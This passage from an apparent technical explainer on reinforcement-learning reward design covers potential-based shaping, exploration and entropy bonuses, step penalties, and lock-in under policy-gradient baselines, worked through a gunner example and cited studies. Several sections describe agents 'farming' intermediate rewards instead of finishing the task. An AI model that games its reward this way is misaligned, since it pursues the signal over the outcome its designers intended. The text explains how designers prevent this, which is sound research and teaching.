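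Grześ had earlier suggested dropping the shaping reward on the final step, but that doesn't work because the states just before the end can have similar differences in potential. The 2017 paper instead sets the potential to zero at whatever state a game stops in, but the same state can keep its normal potential in other games that pass through it.

Time limits make this mistake easy, because they can stop a game in any state. Suppose the gunner has 20 steps, and the designer uses the larger potentials, with Φ = 3 for a nearly sunk target. Sinking the target now earns 1 − 3 = −2. Four rounds of hits and repairs take all 20 steps and leave the target nearly sunk again. If the designer forgets to set the potential to zero at the time limit, those rounds earn 0.818 × 3 − 3 = −0.55, so the gunner earns more by never sinking the target. With the potential set to zero, they earn −3, so sinking the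 target is better.

Leftover potential can also change what several agents do together. Grześ shows this with a two-player coordination game whose endings are worth 10, 9 and −10. A large enough potential on the worst ending makes it a new equilibrium, where neither player gains by switching alone.

### When training stops too early

The theorem concerns the best policy, and a learner may be far from it when training ends. With the larger potentials, the first two attempts can mislead a gunner whose estimates start at 0 into preferring another hit to sinking the target. Sinking the target moves that action's estimate to 0.1 × (1 − 3) = −0.2. Another hit, which raises the potential from 3 to 4, moves the estimate for hitting to 0.1 × (0.99 × 4 − 3) = 0.096.

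The repairs will eventually correct this, but slowly. Each full round of hits and repairs lowers the estimates around the loop by only about 0.1 per cent of their distance from their long-run level. A gunner that always picks the action with the higher estimate needs more than a thousand rounds before it sinks most of the targets it could. If training stops before then, the gunner will still farm, even though winning is the best policy under its rewards.

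### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee survives if the agent uses the potential that each state had when the agent arrived there:

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

The cancellation still works because each potential is added once and subtracted once. If the agent revised Φ(s) between arriving in s and leaving it, the two values would no longer match. Forbes and colleagues note that no choice of starting estimates can reproduce this kind of shaping. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on the result to keep improving a potential throughout training.

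Sometimes the designer would rather reward an action than a state. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended potentials to pairs of states and actions in 2003. The best values then shift by Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions, so the agent must add Φ(s, a) back to its estimates before it chooses an action. With that correction, shaping still leaves the best policy unchanged.

### Arbitrary advice and a failed proof

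Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, tried to combine the two extensions so that a designer could write down any reward and have a program turn it into a safe one. Call the designer's reward for an action A(s, a). While the agent learns its main task, it also learns a second value function, Φ, that treats −A as its reward. Once Φ is accurate, it satisfies on average

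Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a). The potential-based reward therefore equals the designer's advice on average.

They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner. The advice was a reward of 1 for each move right or down. An agent that received the advice directly did worse as training went on, because it found a loop that kept earning the reward. An agent that received it through the learned potential reached the goal sooner than an agent with no advice. They claimed that the best values shifted by the initial potential, Φ₀(s, a). If so, a designer who set Φ₀ to zero would have no correction to make.

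*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan coauthored, identified the error. The cancellation leaves the potential from the state where the sum starts. For a decision at time t, that is the agent's current estimate, Φₜ(s, a), which differs between actions. The original derivation was right only for the first decision. A more intuitive reason to doubt the claim is that once Φ has converged, the agent receives the designer's advice on average, just as it would if the advice were an ordinary reward, and ordinary rewards can change the best policy.

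The earlier experiments used only good advice, so they did not reveal the problem. Behboudian and colleagues built a 2 × 2 grid in which the adviser rewarded moves away from the goal. The 2015 method never settled on the best policy, even with much more exploration. Adding Φₜ(s, a) back to the estimates fixed that, but then even good advice slowed learning. When the advice is always positive, Φ keeps falling, so the value the agent adds back is lower than the one that shaped its earlier rewards. The correction therefore biases the agent against the actions the adviser recommends.

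Their replacement, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), doesn't change the rewards. The agent learns the advice separately, uses it to influence its choice of actions, and reduces that influence to zero before training ends. The agent learned faster with good advice on both grids and on a pole-balancing task, and recovered from bad advice on the small grid. But the researchers tuned the fading speed to the quality of the advice, and on the small grid they faded good advice ten times more slowly than bad advice. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good would have to guess how fast to fade it.

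### Exploration bonuses

Many agents also receive bonuses for reaching unfamiliar states. The bonus typically shrinks as a state becomes familiar, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an uncorrected bonus can still lead an agent to favour novelty over finishing the task. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) makes the same point about E3B and NovelD, two newer bonuses that reward novelty within a single episode.

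In 2024, Forbes and colleagues proposed giving the agent such a bonus as usual, then subtracting the accumulated total, adjusted for discounting, on the last step of the episode. They proved that this preserves the best policy if no bonus depends on actions the agent has yet to take. They also proved that a more general version, which subtracts each bonus after a chosen delay, covers every potential-based reward that preserves the best policy.

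They tested both in DoorKey, a small grid game in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal worth 1. The bonus for the mth visit to a state in an episode was 0.025/m. With γ = 0.995, one step of delay costs at most 0.005, so each of the first four visits to a state can earn more than the delay costs. After 10 million steps of training, the average episode lengths were as follows:

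| Bonus | Average steps per episode |
|---|---|
| None | 634.8 |
| Plain bonus | 62.0 |
| Subtracted at the end of the episode | 634.7 |
| Subtracted at the end, after removing the average bonus from each step | 51.2 |
| Subtracted ten steps later | 37.6 |
| Subtracted one step later | 35.7 |

Episodes stopped after 640 steps, so an average near 635 means the agent almost never reached the goal. All four corrected bonuses leave the same policy best, yet one agent learned almost nothing and another took about 15 steps longer than necessary. Reducing the bonus from 0.025/m to 0.02/m raised the one-step version's average episode length from the shortest in the table to 634.5 steps.

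These methods work less well in longer games. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested them on Montezuma's Revenge, with a bonus for unfamiliar screens, as measured by a neural network. Subtracting all the bonuses at the end never scored a point, though they ran each version only once. The final deduction has to make up for the discounting since the start, so it equals the discounted total of the bonuses divided by γᴺ⁻¹. For an episode of 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99, that multiplies the total by about 23,000. Subtracting each bonus one step later worked better but still scored below the plain bonus. PIES did well at first, but its score fell as its bonus shrank to zero by halfway through training, and it did not recover.

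Their own method, ADOPS, changes a bonus only when the bonus would reverse whether an action looks better or worse than the current policy. One network estimates future game points and another estimates future bonuses. If an action is worse than the current policy in game points but the bonus would make it look at least as good, ADOPS lowers the bonus just enough to prevent that. It raises the bonus in the opposite case. The corrected bonus need not have the potential-based form. This is consistent with the 1999 converse because ADOPS relies on estimates from the particular game.

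A version that phased in the corrections during training scored higher than the plain bonus over 20 runs of each (p = 0.038), and halving the bonus made it learn faster. But the guarantee is weaker than the one for a fixed potential. The main proof assumes exact values and a learner that won't settle on a policy if changing a single action would improve it. Forbes and colleagues allow for approximate values only by assuming that the estimates converge and their errors stay bounded. The experiment measured scores, so the results don't show whether the best policy stayed the same.

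## Too little reward: why an agent may not learn that it is doing well

If a designer multiplies every reward by a thousand, the best policy stays the same, so no reward is too small in absolute terms. But a reward of 0.005 for a hit can be too small for the gunner to learn from relative to something else. It may be less than the gunner already expected, too small to distinguish from random variation, or too small to outweigh a bonus for acting at random. Even a large reward may have little effect on a decision made many steps before it arrives.

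### What the agent already expects

A Q-learner raises its estimate for an action only when the outcome beats that estimate. On the first update, the action and the best action in the next state both still have the starting estimate, Q₀, so the update rule gives

new estimate = Q₀ + α[h − (1 − γ)Q₀]

The estimate rises if h, the reward for a hit, is above (1 − γ)Q₀ and falls if it is below. Suppose the starting estimate Q₀ is 1, with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1. An agent that collected 0.01 on every step forever would have a return of 1, so a starting estimate of 1 is equivalent to 0.01 per step. A hit worth 0.05 therefore raises the estimate to 1.004, while one worth 0.005 lowers it to 0.9995. After the smaller reward, the gunner rates the successful shot below shots it has never tried, even though the hit was progress.

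Often this only delays learning. Suppose the gunner can aim in three ways, only one of which hits, and a miss doesn't end the game. After the hit earns less than estimated, the gunner tries the other two aims. Each earns nothing, so its estimate falls to 0.999. The aim that hit now has the highest estimate, so the gunner returns to it. Some designers set high starting estimates on purpose, because an agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate then has to try every action before it settles on one.

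The delay can be long, though. As long as the estimates in later states are also falling, each unrewarded try lowers an estimate by only 0.1 per cent, so halving it takes about 700 tries. In a large game, training may end before then.

In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Henrik Müller and Daniel Kudenko trained an agent to cross a 25 × 25 grid from one corner to the opposite one, using the optimal value function V\* as the potential. With this potential, the best moves earn 0 and all other moves earn less. When the agent's value estimates started at 1, every move turned out worse than estimated. When they started at −1, even wrong moves could raise an estimate. In both cases, the agent failed to learn the route within 100,000 steps.

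An agent that started at 0 learned quickly but took much longer to become reliable, because an untried move, at 0, tied with the best one. The best start was slightly below 0, so that only the right move rose above the rest. (The paper prints this value as 0.01 but describes it as pessimistic, so it was presumably −0.01.)

### Fitting a potential to the starting estimates

Müller and Kudenko turned this into general conditions for a useful potential. Let r be the ordinary reward on every step before the goal, and let s′ have a higher potential than s. A move from s to s′ should raise the agent's estimate, and the reverse move should lower it:

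r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q₀

r + γΦ(s) − Φ(s′) < (1 − γ)Q₀

Staying in a state should not raise the estimate either. With γ = 0.99, a hit that raises the potential from 0.30 to 0.40 earns the gunner 0.096, which meets the first condition only if Q₀ is below 9.6.

A designer might try to overcome high starting estimates by multiplying the potential, but the end of the game limits how far this can go. Reaching the goal should raise an estimate and any other ending should lower it, which gives

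r − (1 − γ)Q₀ < Φ(s) < W − (1 − γ)Q₀

These limits seem slightly wrong unless Q₀ is 0. No estimate follows the last step, so the agent compares its final reward with the whole of Q₀, and the limits should be r − Q₀ and W − Q₀. Either way, they are W − r apart, so with r = 0 and W = 1, all the potentials have to fit into a range of 1. The gunner that gave a nearly sunk target a potential of 3 exceeded the upper limit, so the first time it sank a target, its estimate for sinking fell.

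If the potential only ranges from 0 to 1, it can rise only slightly at each step of a long task. Crossing the 25 × 25 grid takes 48 moves, so a potential that rises evenly gains 0.021 per move. With γ = 0.95, discounting takes away 5 per cent of the potential at each move. This loss exceeds the gain once the agent is about 40 per cent of the way to the goal, and from then on the agent receives a negative shaping reward for moving closer.

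Müller and Kudenko avoid this by making the potential grow exponentially. In their experiments it grows by a factor of 32 over its full range. On a 48-move route that is 7.5 per cent per move, more than the 5.3 per cent needed to offset the discounting.

To correct for the starting estimates, they add the same constant to the potential of every state except the end states:

constant = r/(1 − γ) − Q₀

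If r = 0, this subtracts Q₀ from each potential. For the gunner with Q₀ = 1, it adds 0.01 to the reward on every step before the last. A hit worth 0.005 now earns 0.015 and raises the estimate to 1.0005. By Wiewiora's equivalence, the gunner learns as if its estimates had started at 0. Sun and colleagues had studied a similar constant in 2022, but they added it to every reward, including the last, which can change the best policy in games that end.

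Müller and Kudenko tested the shift on a grid with γ = 0.95, starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1, and a potential based on the distance to the goal. When only the goal earned a reward, the agent learned the route within 250,000 steps if the shift matched its starting estimates, and made no progress otherwise.

When each step instead gave a reward of −1 and the potential was shifted by the matching constant, about −20, some runs succeeded very quickly and others never did. The potential must be zero wherever a game ends, so the agent receives about 20 extra reward at any ending, including the time limit after 250 steps. Some agents kept returning to a square where time had once run out.

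They also tried the method on two standard control tasks, using a neural network to estimate the values. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and gets a reward of 1 per step, so according to the theory they should subtract about 1 from each reward. The agent learned the task when they subtracted any of the amounts they tried or left the rewards unchanged, but its score ended up near zero whenever they added to the rewards. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and each step gives a reward of −1. The theory's recommended shift is therefore to add about 1, and this gave the best results. The only other setting that reliably solved the task was no shift.

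The grid results are a best case because the potential was a perfect guide to the goal. The Cart Pole results support the predicted direction of the shift but give little evidence about its exact size. The theory is also less exact for neural networks, because training on one state changes the estimates for states the agent has not yet visited, so Q₀ is no longer a fixed number.

### Random variation in returns

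A small reward can also be hard to distinguish from luck. Suppose one opening shot always earns h and another never does, while the rest of the game is so haphazard that the gunner sinks the ship in half its games after either shot. Ignoring discounting, the returns after each shot have a standard deviation of 0.5, and their averages differ by h. After n tries of each shot, the difference between the two observed averages has a standard error of 0.5√(2/n). For h to be twice this error, the gunner needs

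n = 2/h²

| Reward for the hit | Tries needed of each shot |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 50 |
| 0.04 | 1,250 |
| 0.02 | 5,000 |
| 0.01 | 20,000 |

Halving h quadruples the number of tries the gunner needs to notice the hit. Multiplying both W and h by ten makes no difference, because the variation in returns also grows tenfold. But if the designer multiplies only W by ten, the gunner needs a hundred times as many tries. Raising h reduces the number of tries, but h must stay below the limit that prevents farming. At γ = 0.99 and with five steps between hits, that limit is 0.049, so the designer can't bring the number of tries much below 1,000 this way.

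The formula assumes that the agent gives every try equal weight. An agent with a learning rate of 0.1 moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new return, so it gives most weight to recent games, and its estimates are about as noisy as an average of 19 returns. With h = 0.02, it would rate the better shot higher only about 55 per cent of the time, however long it trained. To distinguish the shots as reliably as in the table, it would need a learning rate of about 0.0004.

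This problem is smaller in one-step Q-learning, which adds the reward for the hit to an estimate of later rewards, not to the result of a single game. That estimate already averages over many endings.

### A bonus for acting at random

Many agents receive an entropy bonus, an extra reward for acting randomly, which keeps them exploring. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices:

H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

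With two actions, the policy's entropy H is 0 if the agent always picks the same one and 0.69 if it picks each half the time. On every step the agent receives r + τH, where τ, usually called the temperature, is the weight of the entropy bonus.

Under this objective, the best policy picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q(s, a)/τ), where Q now includes future bonuses. *Weighted Entropy Modification for Soft Actor-Critic* (2020) calls this a Boltzmann distribution. With τ = 0.1 and two actions whose values differ by 0.01, the odds are e^0.1 to 1, so the agent picks the better action only 52.5 per cent of the time, even if it has learned both values exactly.

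If the gap were ten times larger, the split would be 73 to 27. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant therefore changes this agent's behaviour, because the bonus doesn't grow with them.

The bonus can reward the gunner for putting off a win. If h = 0, another hit earns nothing, and waiting one round reduces the return by 0.049. But choosing between finishing and waiting with equal probability earns a bonus of 0.1 × 0.69 = 0.069, and each round of waiting brings another such choice. If the bonus applies only to this decision, the best policy finishes 41 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent when W = 10.

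Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, showed the effect of reward scale on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. Their algorithm trains one neural network to choose actions and others to estimate values, and includes the entropy bonus when training both kinds. Dividing the bonus's weight, τ, by ten has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying every reward by ten, so they fixed τ at 1 and varied the reward scale.

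The robot's policy became nearly uniform when the rewards were small, and the robot performed much worse. With large rewards, it learned quickly at first, but its policy became almost deterministic, so it explored too little and got stuck on a poor solution. A scale between these extremes gave faster learning and a better final result.

The best scale varied between tasks. Haarnoja and colleagues used a scale of 5 for Ant and three other simulated robots, and 10 and 20 for two versions of a humanoid. These scales are equivalent to leaving the rewards unscaled and weighting the bonus by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Haarnoja and colleagues reported that the reward scale was the only setting they had to tune.

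That was true of the first version, but *SACn* (2025) describes a later method from the same researchers that adjusts the weight during training to keep the entropy above a chosen minimum. If every reward becomes ten times larger, the weight can rise to match. This doesn't help the gunner notice a hit whose reward is small compared with W, because both rewards are weighed against the same entropy bonus.

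Designers may also limit the adjustment. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) describes an underwater robot that learns to follow a pipeline in simulation, with a weight that adjusts automatically but can't fall below 0.018. At that minimum, a gap of 0.01 between two actions would produce a split of 64 to 36. The same project lowered γ from 0.99 to 0.95 to shorten the robot's planning horizon relative to a bonus for completing the route. That change cuts the present value of a bonus 100 steps away from 37 per cent of its full size to 0.6 per cent.

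### Distance from the final reward

Noise and entropy bonuses matter most when the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second best, is small. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) cites earlier work suggesting that a large gap reduces the effect of estimation errors and speeds up learning.

Discounting shrinks the gap for decisions far from the final reward. If the reward is d steps of discounting away and the second-best action wastes one step, the gap is

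γᵈW − γᵈ⁺¹W = γᵈ(1 − γ)W

For W = 1, this gives:

| Steps to the final reward | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.0090 | 0.0010 |
| 100 | 0.000003 | 0.0037 | 0.0009 |
| 500 | Practically 0 | 0.00007 | 0.0006 |

With a low γ, each step of delay greatly reduces the return, which separates the actions near the goal but shrinks the final reward almost to nothing further away. A high γ preserves the distant reward, but a wasted step then barely lowers the return. For a reward 100 steps away, γ = 0.99 gives nearly the largest possible gap in return between the better action and one that wastes a step, and that gap is only 0.0037. With the noise from the earlier example, the gunner would need about 150,000 tries of each action to detect it. With an entropy bonus of weight 0.1, the gunner would choose the better action 50.9 per cent of the time.

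An intermediate reward helps because it arrives without this delay. If one shot hits and another misses, a reward of 0.02 for the hit adds 0.02 to the difference between their returns, more than five times the amount by which a wasted step reduces the return at that distance.

### Rewarding the goal or penalizing every step

A designer can also make decisions far from the goal easier to learn without rewarding partial success, for example by penalizing the agent for every step until it reaches the goal. Sowerby and colleagues compared this step penalty with a goal reward on a line of 60 states. The agent started at the left end, the goal was at the right end, and γ was 0.95.

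With a goal reward of 1, the smallest action gap was 0.0024. With a penalty of 1 per step, it was 0.0485, about 20 times as large, and Q-learning learned the route faster. The goal was 59 steps away and the discount factor was 0.95. With the goal reward, a wasted step delays the reward and so reduces the return by 5 per cent of 0.95⁵⁹. With the penalty, a wasted step adds one more penalty at the end, which reduces the return by the whole of 0.95⁵⁹.

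The larger gap can't fully explain this result. A goal reward of 20 would produce the same gap, yet a Q-learner whose estimates start at 0 would learn no faster from 20 than from 1. The penalty also makes a starting estimate of 0 optimistic, because all the true values are negative when every step gives a reward of −1. With γ = 0.95, starting the estimates at 0 and giving −1 on every step is equivalent to starting them at 20 and giving 19 at the goal and 0 elsewhere.

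Earlier researchers had concluded that an untrained agent's time to reach a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states. Koenig and Simmons (1993) proved in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* that a simple change to the rewards or the starting estimates prevents this. The journal version, *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, describes the change to the rewards as penalizing the agent for each action.

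When the only reward is at the goal and the agent's estimates start at 0, it wanders at random until it first reaches the goal. On the 60-state line, this takes about 3,500 steps on average, which is slow but manageable. If every wrong move sent the agent back to the start, it would take about 10¹⁸ steps.

With a penalty, the agent learns from its first action. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons analyse a Q-learner that receives a reward of −1 for each action, starts with estimates of 0 and replaces each old estimate entirely with the new one. When it first tries an action, the estimate for that action falls to −1 or below, while untried actions stay at 0. It therefore tries every action in a state before repeating any of them. After that, low estimates spread back from well-explored areas and push the agent towards less familiar ones.

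They proved that if actions have predictable effects and the agent can get from any state to any other, the number of steps this agent needs to reach the goal grows at most with the cube of the number of states, n. They also constructed a case in which any method that starts with no information about what its actions do may need (n³ − n)/6 steps, which is 35,990 for 60 states. No such method can therefore have a worst case that grows more slowly than n³, although one that stores a map of where it has been can be faster in particular environments.

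The penalty works less well when the game can end in failure. *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2002) studies the choice between goal rewards and penalties for robots that might meet traps such as staircases. For these robots, reaching the goal matters more than reaching it quickly.

A penalty on each step can teach the gunner to give up. Suppose it can either sink the ship for certain in 15 steps, for a reward of 1, or let the ship escape on the first step, which ends the game. With γ = 0.99, letting the ship escape gives the higher return once the penalty exceeds about 0.067 per step. An untrained gunner rarely sinks anything, so it would learn to give up at a much smaller penalty.

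## Too much reward: how an agent settles on whatever it did first

Suppose the gunner has one shell left and a nearly sunk target. It can sink the ship for a reward of W = 1 or score another hit for h = 0.5, and the game ends after either shot. Sinking the ship is the best policy because the gunner can't collect the hit reward more than once per game. Even so, a learner that happens to score the hit first may keep choosing it for thousands of games.

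This is lock-in, where the rewards favour the right behaviour but the learner stops trying it too soon. A designer can tell lock-in from farming by making the agent try the intended action a few times. A locked-in agent then changes its policy, while a farming agent eventually goes back to farming because it earns more reward.

### How one early reward can decide the policy

Take the policy-gradient learner from the first section, with a preference for each action, both preferences at 0, and α = 0.5. What it learns from its first shot depends on the baseline:

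| Baseline | Chance of a hit, after taking a hit | Chance of sinking, after sinking the ship |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rises from 0.50 to 0.56 | Rises from 0.50 to 0.62 |
| 0.75 | Falls from 0.50 to 0.47 | Rises from 0.50 to 0.53 |

A baseline of 0.75 is halfway between the two rewards, so the gunner becomes more likely to sink the ship after either shot. With a baseline of 0, both rewards are above it, and the gunner becomes more likely to repeat whichever shot it took. The increase is larger for the shot that sinks the ship, but it happens only in games where the gunner takes that shot.

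With rewards this small, the gunner soon recovers from a bad start. After a first hit, it still chooses to sink the ship 44 per cent of the time, and about two gunners in three make that choice within the next two games.

Now multiply both rewards by 20, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The first hit earns 10 and raises the chance of another from 0.50 to 0.993. The gunner now tries to sink the ship only about once in 150 games, and each further hit makes that rarer. After n more hits the chance is about 1 in 150 + 10n, and the chance of going N games without a single attempt is roughly

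(1 + N/15)^(−0.1)

After 15,000 games, half of the gunners that started with a hit would still not have tried to sink the ship, and after a million games, a third still would not have tried. Sinking it just once would earn a reward of 20 and immediately reverse a gunner's preference.

The exponent in this formula is −1/(2αh), so the delay depends on the learning rate and the reward for the hit. At the original h of 0.5, the exponent is −2, and the chance that the gunner still hasn't tried the shot quickly becomes negligible. The final reward, W, does not appear in the formula, so raising it can't help a gunner that never takes the shot that earns it. Raising W relative to a fixed h does discourage farming.

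A baseline that averages past returns gives only partial protection. If the first hit comes after many games with no reward, the average is still close to 0, so almost all of h counts as better than expected.

### A bandit with two arms

In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied this effect in bandits, which are games with a single state where the agent repeatedly chooses between actions called arms. They call an agent's tendency to repeat what it has just done "committal" behaviour.

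In their simplest bandit, one arm earned 1, the other earned 0, and the baseline was −1. Subtracting the baseline adds 1 to each reward, so the agent learned as if the arms earned 2 and 1 with no baseline. Whichever arm it pulled therefore seemed better than expected.

The agent learned by natural policy gradient, a variant that adjusts each update for its effect on the policy's probabilities. Ordinary updates shrink as the policy becomes certain of the action it keeps taking, but natural ones don't. If the agent chooses the better arm with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), the updates are

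after the better arm: θ ← θ + 2α/p

after the worse arm: θ ← θ − α/(1 − p)

The average change in θ is p × 2α/p − (1 − p) × α/(1 − p) = α, so the agent moves towards the better arm on average, whatever the value of p. A single run can still settle on the worse arm. If α = 0.5 and p starts at 0.50, four draws of the worse arm in a row lower p to 0.27, 0.16, 0.09 and then 0.06. Each further draw of the worse arm multiplies p by about 0.6, so the agent may never draw the better arm again.

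If the agent did draw the better arm at p = 0.06, θ would jump by about 18 and it would choose that arm almost every time. These rare, very large corrections keep the average right, but about 24 per cent of runs from this starting point never get one.

Chung and colleagues ran the bandit 100 times, for 200 steps each, at three step sizes. As the step size grew, the share of runs that ended on the worse arm rose from 5 to 14 to 22 per cent. Multiplying the rewards and the baseline by a constant c multiplies every update by c, just as multiplying the step size α by c would. Making the rewards larger without changing the step size should therefore cause the same increase in lock-in.

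They also proved a lower limit on the chance that the agent draws the worse arm for ever. For a baseline b below 0 and a starting value θ₀ of 0 or less,

P(worse arm for ever) ≥ (1 − e^θ₀)(1 − e^(θ₀ + αb))^(−1/(αb))

The worse arm earns 0, so its reward exceeds the baseline by −b. With θ₀ = −1, the agent starts with a 27 per cent chance of choosing the better arm. The table compares the formula with the exact chance, found by multiplying the probabilities of the worse arm step by step:

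| Step size × worse arm's excess over the baseline | Lower limit from the formula | Chance of permanent lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The chance can't rise above 0.73, because 27 per cent of runs draw the better arm on the first step. As with the gunner, the better arm's reward doesn't affect these figures.

### Baselines that prevent lock-in

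In this bandit, any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 prevents lock-in, because pulling either arm then makes the agent more likely to choose the better one. Designers usually choose a baseline to make the updates less variable, and Chung and colleagues asked whether this lower variability was the reason the agent avoided lock-in.

They used three arms worth 1, 0.7 and 0, and started the agent with an 88 per cent chance of choosing the worst arm and less than a 1 per cent chance of choosing the best. They calculated the baseline that makes the updates least variable, then tried baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below it, which both increase the variability by the same amount.

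Some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline settled on the second-best arm, worth 0.7, while all 15 with the higher baseline reached the best arm. Some runs settled on the second-best arm even with the least variable baseline, because that baseline can fall below 0.7. When it does, drawing the second-best arm makes the agent more likely to draw it again. Runs locked in less often when the starting policy was more even, and the baseline had less effect when the learning rate was smaller.

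A fixed baseline between 0.7 and 1 would guarantee that the agent reaches the best arm, but the designer would have to know the two highest rewards in advance. The average reward under the current policy is a more practical baseline, and all the runs that used it reached the best arm, though slowly.

Similar effects appeared in small mazes. In a 5 × 5 grid with a near goal worth 0.8 and a far goal worth 1, agents with negative baselines learned faster but sometimes settled on a policy worse than going to the far goal. In a larger grid of four rooms, the furthest room held a goal worth 1, and two nearer rooms held goals worth 0.6 and 0.3. With a baseline 1 below the minimum-variance baseline, the agent settled on a policy that reached no goal before time ran out, because nearly every action had seemed better than expected, including those that led nowhere.

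A higher baseline is not always better, though. With ordinary policy gradient in the four rooms, raising or lowering the baseline by a fixed amount made little difference. When the change was matched to the size of the updates, the higher baseline kept the agent exploring longer but lowered its score.

Another remedy is to make the agent draw every arm often enough and correct the updates for the extra draws. Chung and colleagues proved that the agent then settles on the best arm with any bounded baseline, as long as the smallest chance of drawing an arm falls more slowly than 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far. An entropy bonus also keeps the agent from becoming certain too early, but it stops the agent from ever fully settling on the best arm.

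### How fast an agent commits

In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) proposed the committal rate, a measure of how quickly a learning method commits to an action. If the agent draws the same arm on every step, its chance of drawing any other arm falls. The committal rate is the highest power κ for which that chance falls at least as fast as 1/t^κ. They proved that if the rate is above 1 for any of the worse arms, the agent may never reach the best one.

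The limit is 1 because of how small chances add up. Suppose the agent tries something else with probability 1/t at each step t, starting from the second. The chance that it has tried nothing else by step N is 1/N, which falls towards zero. If the probability is 1/t² instead, that chance always stays above one half.

Ordinary policy gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1 when all rewards are positive, because its updates shrink as the policy becomes more deterministic. Natural policy gradient without a baseline has an infinite rate, because its chance of trying any other action falls exponentially.

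*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that ordinary policy gradient converges to the best arm of a bandit with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, provided that no two arms have the same average reward. Since a larger reward scale acts like a higher learning rate, no finite scale can make such a learner settle permanently on a worse arm.

It can still lock the learner in for longer than anyone is likely to train it. The same paper tested a bandit with four arms, whose average rewards were 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. After a million steps, the results were:

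| Learning rate | Runs still far from the best policy, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 |

A learning rate of 1,000 has the same effect as a rate of 1 with all the rewards multiplied by 1,000. Most of the runs at the two highest rates did very well and came closer to the best policy than the runs at lower rates. The paper doesn't explain why the other runs stayed stuck for so long. Going by the gunner's arithmetic, it may be because a larger first update takes the agent nearer to certainty, so it has fewer chances to discover its mistake.

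Mei and colleagues also proved that a method can't both converge faster than 1/t and be certain of finding the best arm, unless it can commit faster to the best arm than to the others. They argue that this trade-off explains why TRPO and PPO, two widely used methods based on natural policy gradient, can give very different results from different random starts. Their solution is to train several agents and keep the best. If 22 per cent of runs fail, as in the two-armed bandit at the largest step size, four independent runs will all fail about 0.2 per cent of the time.

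That explanation is incomplete, because in practice these methods usually subtract a baseline. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that the right baseline lowers the committal rate of natural policy gradient from infinity to 1. Its proof uses the true average reward under the current policy as the baseline. As the agent becomes sure of an arm, this average approaches that arm's reward, and the updates shrink because they depend on the difference between the two. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline, so lower variance can't be what prevents lock-in.

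Recovery can still take a long time. In one simulation with 20 arms and very noisy rewards, the agent started with an 88 per cent chance of choosing an arm worth 0.95. It took about 8 million steps to move to the best arm, which was worth about 0.97.

The average of past rewards is easier to obtain as a baseline than the true average under the current policy, but it may help less. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) describes agents that started with a poor policy and drew the same inferior arm most of the time. Their average past reward settled near that arm's reward, and the paper concludes that this baseline may not help in every case.

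### Agents that estimate values

A Q-learner can settle on its first action even without large rewards. Suppose the gunner's estimates for sinking the ship and taking the hit both start at 0, and it always chooses the action with the higher estimate. If it takes the hit first, with α = 0.1, the estimate for the hit rises to 0.05. The estimate for sinking is still 0, so the gunner never tries to sink the ship. The same would happen with any positive h, or if both rewards were multiplied by 20.

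This learner's choice depends on how h compares with the starting estimates. If both estimates start at 2, the first hit lowers the estimate for hitting to 1.85, so the gunner tries sinking the ship next.

Occasional random choices solve the problem in a short game. If the gunner chooses at random in 10 per cent of games, it sinks the ship in 5 per cent of them. After about 140 games it has sunk the ship seven times, and its estimate for sinking passes 0.5, so it switches to sinking the ship. In a longer task, the better outcome may depend on three such unlikely choices in a row, which the gunner would make only once in about 8,000 attempts.

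*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) showed that adding a positive constant to every reward can also make an agent settle on whatever it did first. In a task that never ends, adding the constant has the same effect as lowering the agent's initial estimates of each action's value. The agent discovers the higher rewards only for actions it tries, so untried actions look poor by comparison.

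A designer can do this by accident, for example by giving the agent a small reward on every step or partial credit for almost anything it does.

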